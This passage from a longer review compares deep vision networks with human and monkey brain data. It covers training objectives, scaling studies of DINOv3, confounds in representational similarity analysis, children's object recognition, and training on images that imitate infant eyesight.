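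This is the most direct challenge to the idea that each region has its own objective, but the researchers may have chosen the wrong tasks. If the dorsal stream learns to estimate the viewer's own movement, as Mineault and colleagues concluded, a network trained on some other spatial task could fail to match it even if the stream does have its own objective. Still pictures are also a limited test of regions that respond to movement and guide action. *Sparse components* acknowledges that a full account of the dorsal and lateral streams would require recordings with a wider range of pictures and tasks.

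Connections can also produce specialisation under a single objective. *The Functional Specialization of Visual Cortex Emerges from Training Parallel Pathways* (2021) trained a network with two parallel pathways on one objective, predicting what comes next in a video. The pathways came to resemble the two main visual pathways of a mouse.

### What counts as one objective

The dispute is partly about counting. Scholte and colleagues note that two cost functions can always be added together to make one:

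combined cost = cost A + λ × cost B,

where λ sets the relative importance of B. Margalit and colleagues' "single" objective has this form too, with a task loss and a spatial loss. Calling the brain's objective one sum or several terms makes no difference to what the brain learns.

It matters whether different regions receive different training signals. In Margalit and colleagues' network, every layer learns from the same task, and specialisation depends on the pictures and the spatial loss. In Marblestone and colleagues' proposal, a region for movement would learn from movement errors that a neighbouring region might never receive.

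An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by showing two groups the same unfamiliar objects equally often, while one group learns to name them and the other learns to grasp them. If vision learns only by telling images apart, both groups should develop similar visual representations. If regions learn from separate signals, the ventral stream should change more in the group that names the objects and the dorsal stream more in the group that grasps them. Attention would complicate the result, because people look at different parts of an object when they grasp it than when they name it.

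Early visual areas may have functions of their own rather than only preparing signals for object recognition. Many neuroscientists treat V1, V2, V3 and V4 as successive stages, like the layers of a network, in which each prepares the input for the next. But four separate networks, each trained directly on recordings from one of these areas, can predict the activity at least as well as one network trained on all four. A network can also predict V4 activity accurately without first computing features like those of V1. V4 may still depend on V1 in the brain, where the two are connected, because a model can reach the same responses by another route. Training on brain activity also doesn't reveal what the areas' objectives might be.

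### From representations to errors

Even if every brain region had a close counterpart among networks, the mismatch between a person and one network might not come from the regions that network lacks. The standard experiment tests the quick naming of objects, which depends on the ventral stream, the part of the brain that object-recognition networks are supposed to resemble. Anyone who blames the mismatch on other regions has to say which of them influence such quick answers and how, because otherwise the explanation could fit any mismatch.

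The argument does justify some caution, because networks that resemble the brain equally well can still use different features. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face and object recognition*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) studied why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They trained five networks with the same design on different combinations of face and object tasks. They compared the networks with brain recordings from 22 people who looked at 96 pictures of real faces, objects that look like faces and similar objects that don't. The recordings came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

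The table shows the highest correlation between each network's distances between pictures and the brain's.

| Training tasks | Peak correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Categorising objects | 0.14 |
| Categorising objects and identifying individual faces | 0.13 |
| Categorising objects and detecting faces | 0.13 |
| Identifying individual faces | 0.08 |
| Identifying individual faces and detecting objects | 0.07 |

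The networks that had learned to categorise objects were nearly tied. But when Gupta and Dobs examined which parts of the pictures led each network to classify an object as a face, only the network trained on both object categories and individual faces relied on face-like features such as "eyes", as people do. Similarity to the brain across the whole set of pictures didn't predict which network would do this, since the network with the highest correlation had never learned to identify faces.

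That result favours the idea that human-like vision requires more than one kind of task. It also shows that adding a task can make a network's strategy more human-like without improving its match to brain activity. But all the correlations are small, and the set of pictures is unusual, because a third were chosen for looking like something they aren't. A network that uses the same features as people may also still make different mistakes.

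Broader evidence suggests that the objective affects how a network behaves. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on faces reproduce many well-known features of human face perception. According to Gupta and Dobs, these include difficulty with upside-down faces and with faces from less familiar ethnic groups. The effects appear in networks trained to identify individuals but not in those trained only to categorise objects.

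A researcher who tested only a network trained on objects might therefore conclude that neural networks don't process faces as people do, when the difference came from the training task. The four-step argument is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. But difficulty with upside-down faces is an average effect, like shape bias, so a network and a person could both show it without failing to recognise the same individuals.

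A network that predicts brain activity well also doesn't always behave like a person. CORnet-S predicted brain activity well without making human-like errors, and Feather and colleagues' networks that best predicted brain activity didn't necessarily produce metamers that people could recognise. An encoding score depends on weights newly fitted to the brain data, whereas the network's own answers depend on its final layer's weights, which may use quite different parts of the network's activity.

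### Combining networks with different objectives

If people's answers depend on brain regions with different objectives, combining networks trained on different objectives should produce more human-like errors. It should also leave fewer pictures that every network gets wrong, provided the networks fail on different pictures.

Suppose three networks each misname 20% of a set of pictures, and the combined system misnames a picture whenever at least two of them do. The table gives the results for three degrees of overlap in their errors. In the middle row, the three networks are either all right or all wrong on each picture in one half of the set, and their outcomes on the rest are independent.

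| κ between each pair | All three fail | Combined system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Combining the networks halves the errors if their failures are unrelated, but doesn't help if they fail in the same cases. The benefit may be small, because in the 2021 comparison of 52 networks, those trained with labels mostly made the same mistakes as those trained without.

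Those two objectives may be too similar to test the prediction fairly. Prince and colleagues point out that sorting pictures into 1,000 categories also teaches a network to tell many similar pictures apart, much as a contrastive objective does. Networks trained to estimate depth, follow movement or plan a grasp might fail on different pictures. But such networks don't name objects, so a researcher would have to train a new final layer for each one on labelled photographs. If all the final layers learned from the same photographs, they could pick up the same shortcuts and make the networks fail on the same pictures again.

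Fewer errors also wouldn't necessarily mean more human-like errors. If the combined system corrected mistakes that people also make but kept those that only networks make, its accuracy would rise while its errors became less like people's. Testing the prediction would require measuring κ and misclassification agreement between the combined system and people, and comparing both with the human-human ceiling.

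The most important control would be a second combined system whose networks all have the same objective but start from different random weights. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy whatever their objectives, and a larger set of units gives a fitted classifier more features to use. The two systems would therefore need the same number of networks and units and the same training pictures. If the system with mixed objectives matched people's errors better on new pictures, the differences between objectives could plausibly be the reason. If both systems improved equally, averaging alone could explain the gain.

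How the networks are combined could also matter. A vote between separately trained networks leaves each one unchanged, whereas brain regions exchange signals as they learn. In Gupta and Dobs's experiment, the human-like features appeared in a single network that learned faces and objects together. Comparing it with two networks, one trained on each task, could show whether the benefit comes from having both sets of features or from learning them in the same system.

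## Do networks become more brain-like as they train and grow?

Most comparisons between networks and brains use fully trained networks that differ in design, size and training images at once, so it is hard to say why one resembles the brain more than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) kept the training objective the same and varied the other factors separately. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, and tested copies saved at different points in training.

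Five of the eight versions had between 21 million and 7 billion weights and were trained on 1.7 billion photographs. The other three each had 300 million weights and were trained on 10 million images. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The same training procedure worked for all three because it needs no labels.

### Three measures of resemblance

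The brain data came from eight people who viewed natural scenes in an fMRI scanner and four who viewed pictures of objects during MEG recordings. Raugel and colleagues calculated an encoding score (the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity) and two scores that compare the order of processing.

For the *spatial score*, they found the layer that best predicted each brain region, then correlated the layer's depth with the region's distance from V1. For the *temporal score*, they found when each layer best predicted the MEG signal, then correlated that time with the layer's depth. Both scores are high if early layers match the early stages of processing in the brain and late layers match the later stages.

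The *half time* of a score is the training step at which it reaches half its final value. The table gives the results for the largest version, which trained for 10 million steps.

| Score | Before training | After training | Half time, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | below 0 | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| Encoding | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Spatial | below 0 | 0.40 | 4% |

The encoding score reached half its final value after only 2% of training, but each step used 4,096 images, so that 2% amounted to about 800 million images.

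These figures need some caution. The encoding score of 0.09 is an average over the cortex, and the best-predicted point reached 0.45. The main text gives the final temporal score as 0.96, but a plot caption gives 0.84. The spatial score depends on how the brain regions are ordered. Raugel and colleagues ordered them by distance from V1 in millimetres, which is only a rough guide to a region's place in the processing sequence. When they instead used a published map that runs from sensory regions to more abstract ones, the score rose from −0.32 to just 0.13.

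### Early visual areas first

Raugel and colleagues also calculated a half time for each of 15 brain regions. The network came to predict V1 and V2 early in training and prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain, much later. The correlation between a region's half time and its distance from V1 was 0.91. In the MEG data, the network likewise came to predict the brain's early responses to a picture before its later ones.

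Regions with long half times also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88), have a thicker cortex (0.77) and respond more slowly (0.71). They contain less myelin (−0.85), the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the order in which a network acquires its representations may therefore model how human vision matures.

The definition of half time could produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose the encoding score for an early visual area rises from 0.15 to 0.40 during training, and the score for a prefrontal area rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The early area's score reaches half its final value, 0.20, after 20% of its total gain. The prefrontal area's score reaches half its final value, 0.03, after 40% of its total gain. The early area would therefore have the shorter half time even if both scores had completed the same share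 of their gain at every step.

The real average score has the same problem. It started at a third of its final value, so it needed only a quarter of its gain to reach half of that value. Measuring when each region completes half of its gain would show how much of the order remains.

The correlations with the four properties of the cortex are also weaker support than four independent correlations would be, because all four properties change together between sensory regions and the regions that combine information from several senses. Anything else that changes steadily along the same path would correlate with all four, even if it had nothing to do with development.

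A larger limitation is that the study used brain data only from adults. The scores show when a network comes to resemble a mature V1 or prefrontal region, but not when those regions acquire their representations in a child. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tracked the order of acquisition only in DINOv3. To support the developmental interpretation, researchers would have to find the same order in recordings from children of different ages.

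### Larger networks and other kinds of image

Encoding scores rose slightly with size, from 0.096 for the version with 21 million weights to 0.101 for 86 million, 0.105 for 300 million and 0.107 for 1.1 billion. Most of the improvement was in prefrontal regions, with little in V1 and V2.

The plots compare these versions after 400,000 steps, although the methods section describes training for 5 million. Larger versions also seemed to learn faster, so their results at 400,000 steps could partly reflect how quickly they learn rather than the level they eventually reach.

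Training raised all three scores even when the only training images were of cells or satellite views, so some of what the network learned from them must also help predict how the brain responds to everyday scenes. The version trained on ordinary photographs scored higher in every region, including V1.

The network trained on ordinary photographs may match the brain best because human brains develop by seeing the kind of things that people photograph. A simpler explanation is that the brain recordings also used ordinary photographs, so only this network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. Raugel and colleagues propose recording from people who look at other kinds of image. If the network trained on satellite images predicted responses to satellite images best, the match between training and test images would matter more than how closely the training images resemble what people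 see.

### A reported loss of resemblance to V1

Another line of work seemed to show that training makes networks less like early visual cortex. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks on 8,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. One of his four learning rules was backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each weight, and the other three were meant to be more plausible for a brain. He then used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with fMRI data from three people who had viewed 720 pictures of objects.

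Over a single pass through the training pictures, the correlation with V1 fell from 0.102 to 0.011 under backpropagation, and fell less under the other learning rules. The correlation with an object-selective region further along the visual pathway rose slightly under backpropagation, from −0.001 to 0.011.

Leutenegger has since withdrawn the main conclusion, that the more brain-like rules preserve the resemblance to V1, because a software fault had rescaled the activity of two networks during testing. After the fault was fixed, a rule called predictive coding lost 0.040 and backpropagation lost 0.031, which reversed their order.

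The size of the test pictures also affected the results. The networks had learned from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, but the analysis used pictures of 224 by 224. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, tested the repaired networks at both sizes. With the larger pictures, backpropagation's correlation with V1 fell from 0.053 to 0.012 after one training pass and recovered only to 0.023, but with the smaller ones it ended where it had started. Predictive coding and one other rule still lost some resemblance to V1 at the smaller size.

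### How the choice of measure reversed the result

The remaining disagreement came mostly from how the analysis treated the average response at each point in V1. Suppose three points respond to one picture with 11, −2 and −9, and to another with 9, 2 and −11. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.94, so V1's responses to the pictures seem almost identical. But if the three points' average responses over many pictures are 10, 0 and −10, subtracting those averages leaves 1, −2 and 1 for the first picture and −1, 2 and −1 for the second, which are exact opposites.

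*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) repeated the comparison with and without these averages, using the original data and the Natural Scenes Dataset, the source of Raugel and colleagues' fMRI recordings. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the backpropagation-trained network's, so positive values favour the untrained one. The first row uses a different scale, so only its sign can be compared with the other rows.

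| Method | Original data (3 people) | Natural Scenes Dataset (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of each point's activity | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| Similarity analysis, averages left in | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Similarity analysis, responses normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Similarity analysis, responses normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Normalising over the whole experiment didn't fully remove the averages from the original data, because all 720 pictures came from a single session. Linear prediction avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each point.

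If the averages are not removed, the distances between pictures mostly reflect how strongly V1 responds to each picture overall. Overall response strength also dominated the untrained network's distances, more than it did the trained network's. This made the untrained network look more like V1, even though it was no better than the trained network at predicting which pictures V1 responded to strongly.

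Before loading the second dataset with the averages left in, Leutenegger predicted that they would favour the untrained network, and they did for all eight people. The explanation is incomplete, because a different measure of distance, which these averages can't affect, still favoured the untrained network in the original data. This is also one researcher's preprint, and 24 of its 88 advance predictions failed.

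For V1, the same trained networks scored below untrained ones on one measure and above them on another, so the reversal comes from the measure and not from the objective or the training pictures. The objective or the pictures could still affect how much a network gains, as the satellite images did for DINOv3. Leutenegger reanalysed only fully trained networks, so a temporary loss early in training is still possible.

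The small gain in the object-selective region has held up better. It was about the same at both picture sizes, and a gain of 0.007 remained after a correction that removed the untrained network's advantage in V1. It also appeared in a similar region in the second dataset. But it largely disappeared when Leutenegger shrank the pictures to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so it seems to depend on fine detail.

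### Do capable networks converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in design and training. That wouldn't necessarily make them more like brains. They could share a strategy that people don't use, just as many convolutional networks make the same mistakes as one another but not the same mistakes as people.

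Raugel and colleagues found some support for convergence when they tested seven other networks, including convolutional ones and vision-language models. The trained versions had similar encoding, spatial and temporal scores, while the untrained versions' scores varied more. But networks with similar scores don't necessarily share a representation. Yang and colleagues found the same encoding score for CLIP and MAE, although the two networks' layers matched the brain's areas in quite different ways.

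*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision networks with fMRI recordings, using a method similar to representational similarity analysis. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the brain better. The correlation was 0.53, so accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in how well the networks match the brain.

Shen and colleagues also followed four sizes of MixNet, a convolutional network, through training. The match with the brain reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training. It began to rise before accuracy did, and the researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance.

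Even if a network comes to resemble the brain before it becomes accurate, that order doesn't show that the resemblance is necessary for accuracy. The final layer can't classify objects until the earlier layers provide useful input, so almost any measure of change in those earlier layers could rise before accuracy does. A better test would be to train a network with a penalty for resembling the brain. If it became as accurate as a network trained without the penalty, the resemblance wouldn't be necessary.

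### A rise followed by a fall

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reached a different conclusion from recordings of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. On the Brain-Score benchmark, more accurate networks predicted these neurons' responses better, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the responses. Above that level, predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

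The researchers found a similar reversal in a second set of recordings, in which monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks and measured their accuracy on a version of ImageNet that five people had also completed. About 30% of the networks performed within the human range, and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

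Higher accuracy and larger training sets were associated with a better match to the neurons, but only among the less accurate networks. Among the rest, none of accuracy, training set size, network size or architecture predicted the match.

In a third comparison, people playing an online game called ClickMe marked the parts of a photograph they thought were most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with *attribution maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training came closest, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. Many networks with higher accuracy matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

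The adversarially trained network may have had an advantage in this test because its training reduces the influence of small changes scattered across the picture. This could make its attribution map cleaner without making its overall strategy more like a human's. Still, the result fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes computed to mislead such networks often also change what people see.

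### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The studies of scale differ in what they varied, whose brains they recorded and how they measured resemblance.

| Study | What varied | Brain data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raugel and colleagues | Size, training and images of one kind of network | Human fMRI and MEG | Resemblance rose with size and training |
| Shen and colleagues | 594 finished networks of many kinds | Human fMRI | Resemblance rose with accuracy |
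| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of finished networks of many kinds | Neurons in monkeys | Resemblance rose with accuracy, then fell |

Raugel and colleagues' results don't contradict the fall, because the study didn't measure recognition accuracy and the gains from size were mainly in prefrontal regions. A larger network could predict those regions better while predicting inferior temporal cortex less well.

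The conflict between the other two studies is harder to dismiss, because Shen and colleagues' fitted line covers accuracies from about 74% to 90%, the range where Linsley and colleagues found a decline on Brain-Score.

Part of the conflict may arise because the two trends describe different sets of networks. Linsley and colleagues traced only the networks that best matched the brain at each level of accuracy, while Shen and colleagues' correlation covers all the networks. Suppose three networks with 70% accuracy have brain scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and three with 85% accuracy have scores of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40. The average rises from 0.33 to 0.42, but the best score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Both trends would be correct, because more accurate networks would usually resemble the brain more even though greater accuracy had stopped producing better models of it.

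The recordings differ too. A point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of many neurons, so it may miss differences that appear when researchers record neurons directly. Fitting the network's features to the brain data could also matter. Linsley and colleagues used an encoding score, which can ignore features the neurons don't share, whereas Shen and colleagues compared the representations without fitting.

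An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one set of networks against human fMRI and monkey recordings of the same pictures, using both methods and reporting the average and best scores. So far, the evidence supports the conclusion that better object recognition no longer reliably produces a better model of inferior temporal cortex, but it doesn't show that better recognition makes networks less like the human brain as a whole.

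### Prediction and mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that a network can predict brain activity without working as the brain does, because many features occur together in ordinary photographs. A network that uses only a cat's fur, for example, could predict the activity of neurons that respond only to its outline. This objection applies to both sides of the question.

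In Leutenegger's results, a simple model that recorded only the brightness and local contrast in each part of a picture predicted V1 better than either the trained or the untrained network in both datasets. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, it scored 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. The trained network may therefore have predicted V1 largely through simple properties that correlate with the features it learned.

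The best reply is that researchers can use a network to change brain activity as well as to predict it. Guo and colleagues, for example, used a network to compute small changes to pictures that reversed the apparent preferences of a monkey's neurons. A network would probably fail this test if it relied on features that merely appear alongside the ones the neurons respond to, because the computed changes can separate features that normally occur together in photographs.

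Linsley and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with a method called *harmonization*, which also rewards them for relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as useful. The networks became better at predicting the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, although the training used no brain recordings. This suggests that how well a network predicts these neurons depends at least partly on whether it uses the same parts of a picture as people do.

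Neither result shows that the network and the brain carry out the same steps. Two systems can respond to the same features but compute them differently, and a network can rely on the same part of a picture as a person but use its texture rather than its shape. Researchers could test for the second possibility by fitting a network to brain responses to ordinary photographs, then using it to predict responses to cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If the network had used fur to predict the activity of neurons that respond to outlines, its predictions should fail on these images.

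## How children and networks learn to recognise objects

Raugel and colleagues followed a network through its training but compared it only with adult brains. Comparisons with children can test whether networks and people reach the same endpoint, whether they acquire abilities in the same order, and whether they need the same amount of experience. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a network that needs a hundred times as many pictures as a child could still learn to recognise aeroplanes before clocks, as children seem to.

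### Children and distorted photographs

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults with a child-friendly version of the standard experiment. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. Children played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, earned stars for correct answers, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

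One group saw pictures in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white. Another saw *eidolons*, pictures with small details shifted so that the outlines break up. A third saw cue-conflict images. The researchers tested five networks on the same pictures. VGG-19 and ResNeXt had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, BiT-M from 14 million, SWSL from 940 million and SWAG from 3.6 billion.

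Accuracy rose with age, most between the groups aged 4–6 and 7–9. But distortion reduced the youngest children's accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults'. Even these children did better on distorted pictures than the two networks trained on ImageNet, while the networks trained on more data sometimes did better than adults.

The youngest children's lower scores came mainly from a few categories. They recognised undistorted aeroplanes almost as well as adults did, but named only 36% of the clocks, while adults named 97%. Huber and colleagues conclude that children gradually add categories without changing how they recognise objects.

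On cue-conflict images, 88% of answers from children aged 4–6 followed shape, compared with 97% from adults and between 8% and 57% from the networks. On distorted pictures, error consistency (κ) averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Children therefore tended to miss the same pictures as adults, which is why the paper's title calls them "small adults".

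The networks didn't agree much with each other either. Their average κ on noisy pictures was never above 0.18, far below what Geirhos and colleagues had found among networks trained only on ImageNet. These five differed greatly in accuracy, which limits κ, and also in their training data.

The difference between people and networks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which gave people an advantage. Each experiment had only three adults, and the youngest children labelled about 60 to 100 pictures each on average, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend for measuring κ. Children's answers followed texture more often than adults' did (12.5% compared with 3.3%), so reliance on texture may fall slightly with age.

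Young children also seem to use a different strategy on some harder pictures. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* describes an experiment with two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to patches of black and white. Many 4- and 5-year-olds asked to find a hat in such an image chose a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. They seemed to match local outlines instead of grouping the patches into a whole object. Children may therefore resemble adults on noisy photographs but not on pictures where they must work out which patches belong together.

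### How many images a child has seen

If people became robust to distortion by seeing huge numbers of images, as networks do, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children have seen by counting *fixations*, the short periods in which the eyes stay still. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations per second, or about 254 million fixations in total.

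Successive fixations often show almost the same thing, so the researchers also made lower estimates. The table gives their figures, in millions of images, from an earlier version of the study, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022).

| Age group | New image at every fixation | About every second | About every eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 | 85 | 11 |
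| 7–9 | 405 | 135 | 17 |
| 10–12 | 571 | 190 | 24 |
| 13–15 | 779 | 259 | 32 |
| Adults | 2,024 | 675 | 84 |

Counting repeated images each time, VGG-19 processed 95 million images during training, ResNeXt 115 million, BiT-M 420 million, SWSL 978 million and SWAG 7.2 billion. SWAG was about as accurate as 13- to 15-year-olds on moderately and heavily distorted pictures (64.2% compared with 65.9%), but it had processed about nine times as many images as the highest estimate for children of that age.

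An even lower estimate, meant to assume one new image per minute, gives a five-year-old 4.2 million images. That is a new image about every 23 seconds, because the researchers divided the number of fixations, rather than the number of seconds, by 60. The correct figure is 1.7 million, which makes children look even more efficient and so doesn't weaken the conclusion.

The way researchers count repeated images matters more. BiT-M was trained on 14 million photographs, each shown 30 times. If repeats are not counted, it was shown about as many images as a six- or seven-year-old has seen, by the eight-second estimate, and it was about as robust as a child of that age. The claim that networks need more data than children therefore depends partly on whether seeing the same photograph again counts as new experience.

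The totals also don't show how much data the networks needed. SWAG may have reached a teenager's level long before its training ended, just as DINOv3 gained much of its resemblance to the brain early on. Testing copies of SWAG saved during training on the same pictures would give a fairer estimate.

Huber and colleagues offer three possible reasons for children's efficiency. Children may get better data, because they move around objects and touch them. They may be born with useful expectations about the world, or they may create extra training data by recombining memories when they imagine or dream. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because it included nobody under four, it also can't separate what children are born with from what they learn in their first years.

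Some learning may begin before birth, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves, with settings based on chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in newborn visual systems. A child's visual system may therefore already have some structure at birth, whereas most networks begin with random weights. The experiment shows that waves can produce such structure in a network, but not how much of a human infant's vision comes from them.

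### Brain activity from age eight to adulthood

Even if children and adults make similar errors, their brains may represent pictures differently. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Everyone viewed the same 48 pictures, 12 each of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain activity at each moment with each network.

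CLIP already matched brain activity in eight-year-olds, whereas networks trained on images without text matched it strongly only in adults. To test whether CLIP captured information that an image-only transformer of the same design lacked, the researchers removed everything in CLIP's representation that they could predict from that transformer. What remained still had a correlation of 0.12 with eight-year-olds' brain activity between 130 and 310 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

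The groups were small, and the results on when each network matched the brain are especially uncertain because Bersch and colleagues tested 176 time points without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine would appear significant by chance, and these would tend to form continuous stretches because brain activity changes smoothly. The correlation of 0.12 avoids this problem because it summarises a single period, but it comes from the layer where CLIP and the other transformer differed most, so it may overstate the usual difference between them.

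Noise could also make networks appear to match the brain at different ages. Suppose the true correlation with the brain is 0.20 for CLIP and 0.14 for an image-only network at every age. If noisier recordings from children halve both values, researchers would measure 0.10 and 0.07. With a threshold of 0.08, only CLIP would seem to match children's brains, although neither true correlation changes with age. Researchers could test this directly by correcting for noise and then checking whether the gap between the two networks shrinks with age.

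Much of CLIP's match to brain activity came from the meaning of the pictures. Two simple descriptions, one of the four categories and one of whether a picture showed something alive, matched adults' brain activity about twice as well as children's. When Bersch and colleagues removed both from the comparison, CLIP's match fell substantially at every age. Learning from text might help a network to separate such categories, but they acknowledge that they can't isolate its effect. They also compared CLIP with a SimCLR network that had the same design and learned from the same images. CLIP again accounted for some of children's brain activity that SimCLR didn't, but the two training objectives differ in more than the use of text.

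All the networks had finished training, so the results concern how the brain changes with age, not the order in which a network learns.

### Geometry, number and the length of a year

In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) compared a network at different stages of training with people of different ages. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 *epochs*, or passes through all the training pictures, and tested it after each. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 400 people aged 6 to 51.

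Each puzzle shows six figures, five of which share a property, such as containing a right angle. A person picks the odd one out. The researchers took the network's answer to be the figure whose internal representation was, on average, least similar to those of the other five. There were 43 puzzles, one per concept, in seven classes.

People improved with age in all seven classes, but ResNet-50 clearly improved in only four:

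- Euclidean geometry, such as straight lines and right angles
- geometrical figures, such as circles and squares
- metric properties, such as distance and the middle of a line
- topology, such as whether a figure has a hole

The network's accuracy stayed low and hardly changed on symmetrical figures, geometrical transformations such as rotation, and *chiral figures*, which differ from their mirror images. Overall, the network was less accurate than people.

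Wang and Varma suggest that people may be born with the concepts the network lacks or learn them at school. A simpler explanation for the chiral figures is that the training program mirrored pictures at random and kept their labels, which teaches a network to ignore the difference between a figure and its mirror image. Training without mirroring would show whether the network could learn this concept.

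The researchers matched two epochs with one year of life because the network trained for 90 epochs and the participants' ages covered 45 years. This puts both curves on the same graph, but it isn't a finding about the speed of learning. If the network had trained for 180 epochs, the same method would have matched four epochs with a year. The method also pairs the network's second epoch with a six-year-old, who already has six years of visual experience.

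Counting images doesn't give a firm conversion either. Two epochs contain 2.56 million images. Huber and colleagues estimate that children aged about five to eight see roughly 1 million to 50 million images a year, depending on what counts as a new image.

Across all the puzzles, human and network accuracy had a correlation of 0.50. This is weak evidence that children and networks develop along the same path, since any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, including a child's height and a network's accuracy. The differences between classes of concept are more informative because they don't require converting epochs into years. Wang and Varma cite an experiment in which children aged 3 to 6 did better than chance on all eight Euclidean concepts but on none of the eight transformations. The network also improved on the Euclidean concepts and hardly at all on the transformations.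 However, each concept had only one puzzle, so some of these results may come from accidental features of the figures. Topology had only four puzzles, so solving one more would raise the network's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

In a second experiment, ResNet-50 processed pictures of one to nine items. People take longer to pick the larger of two numbers when the numbers are close, such as 8 and 9. During training, the network's representations likewise became more similar for close numbers than for distant ones, although the pattern was weak for the most varied pictures, which came from the web. People's judgements of number also become more precise during childhood, but this experiment didn't compare the network with children directly.

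### Training that imitates infant eyesight

A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. If this helps children learn to rely on shape, it might also help a network that starts with similar images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined published measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training pictures. These pictures became clearer as training went on, while the test pictures were always sharp.

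To imitate *acuity*, the ability to see fine detail, they blurred each picture by

σ = 4 × (20/600) × width / (100 × acuity),

where σ is the spread of the blur in pixels. Vision of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, means seeing from 20 feet what an adult with normal sight can see from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 at normal adult acuity. For colour, they mixed a grey version of the picture with the original and gradually increased the original's share.

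Contrast is harder to imitate. A program described each picture as a sum of light and dark waves of different widths, then removed every wave weaker than

threshold = strongest wave × β × (1 − contrast sensitivity) / max(age in months / λ, 1).

Contrast sensitivity rises from 0 to 1 with age, and the researchers chose β and λ. For example, if β is 0.0001, a simulated newborn loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power, and a simulated adult loses none. Faint texture tends to disappear first, and the strong waves that form an object's overall shape remain.

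ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 after ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs. Three versions of the developmental training raised it to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The first version also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the second lowered it by 4.3 points. The method also raised shape bias in eight other convolutional and transformer designs.

Contrast contributed most. Imitating only its development gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.85 for all three changes together. When Lu and colleagues instead presented the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network chose shape less often and texture more often. This suggests that starting with poor vision adds to the benefit of training on varied pictures.

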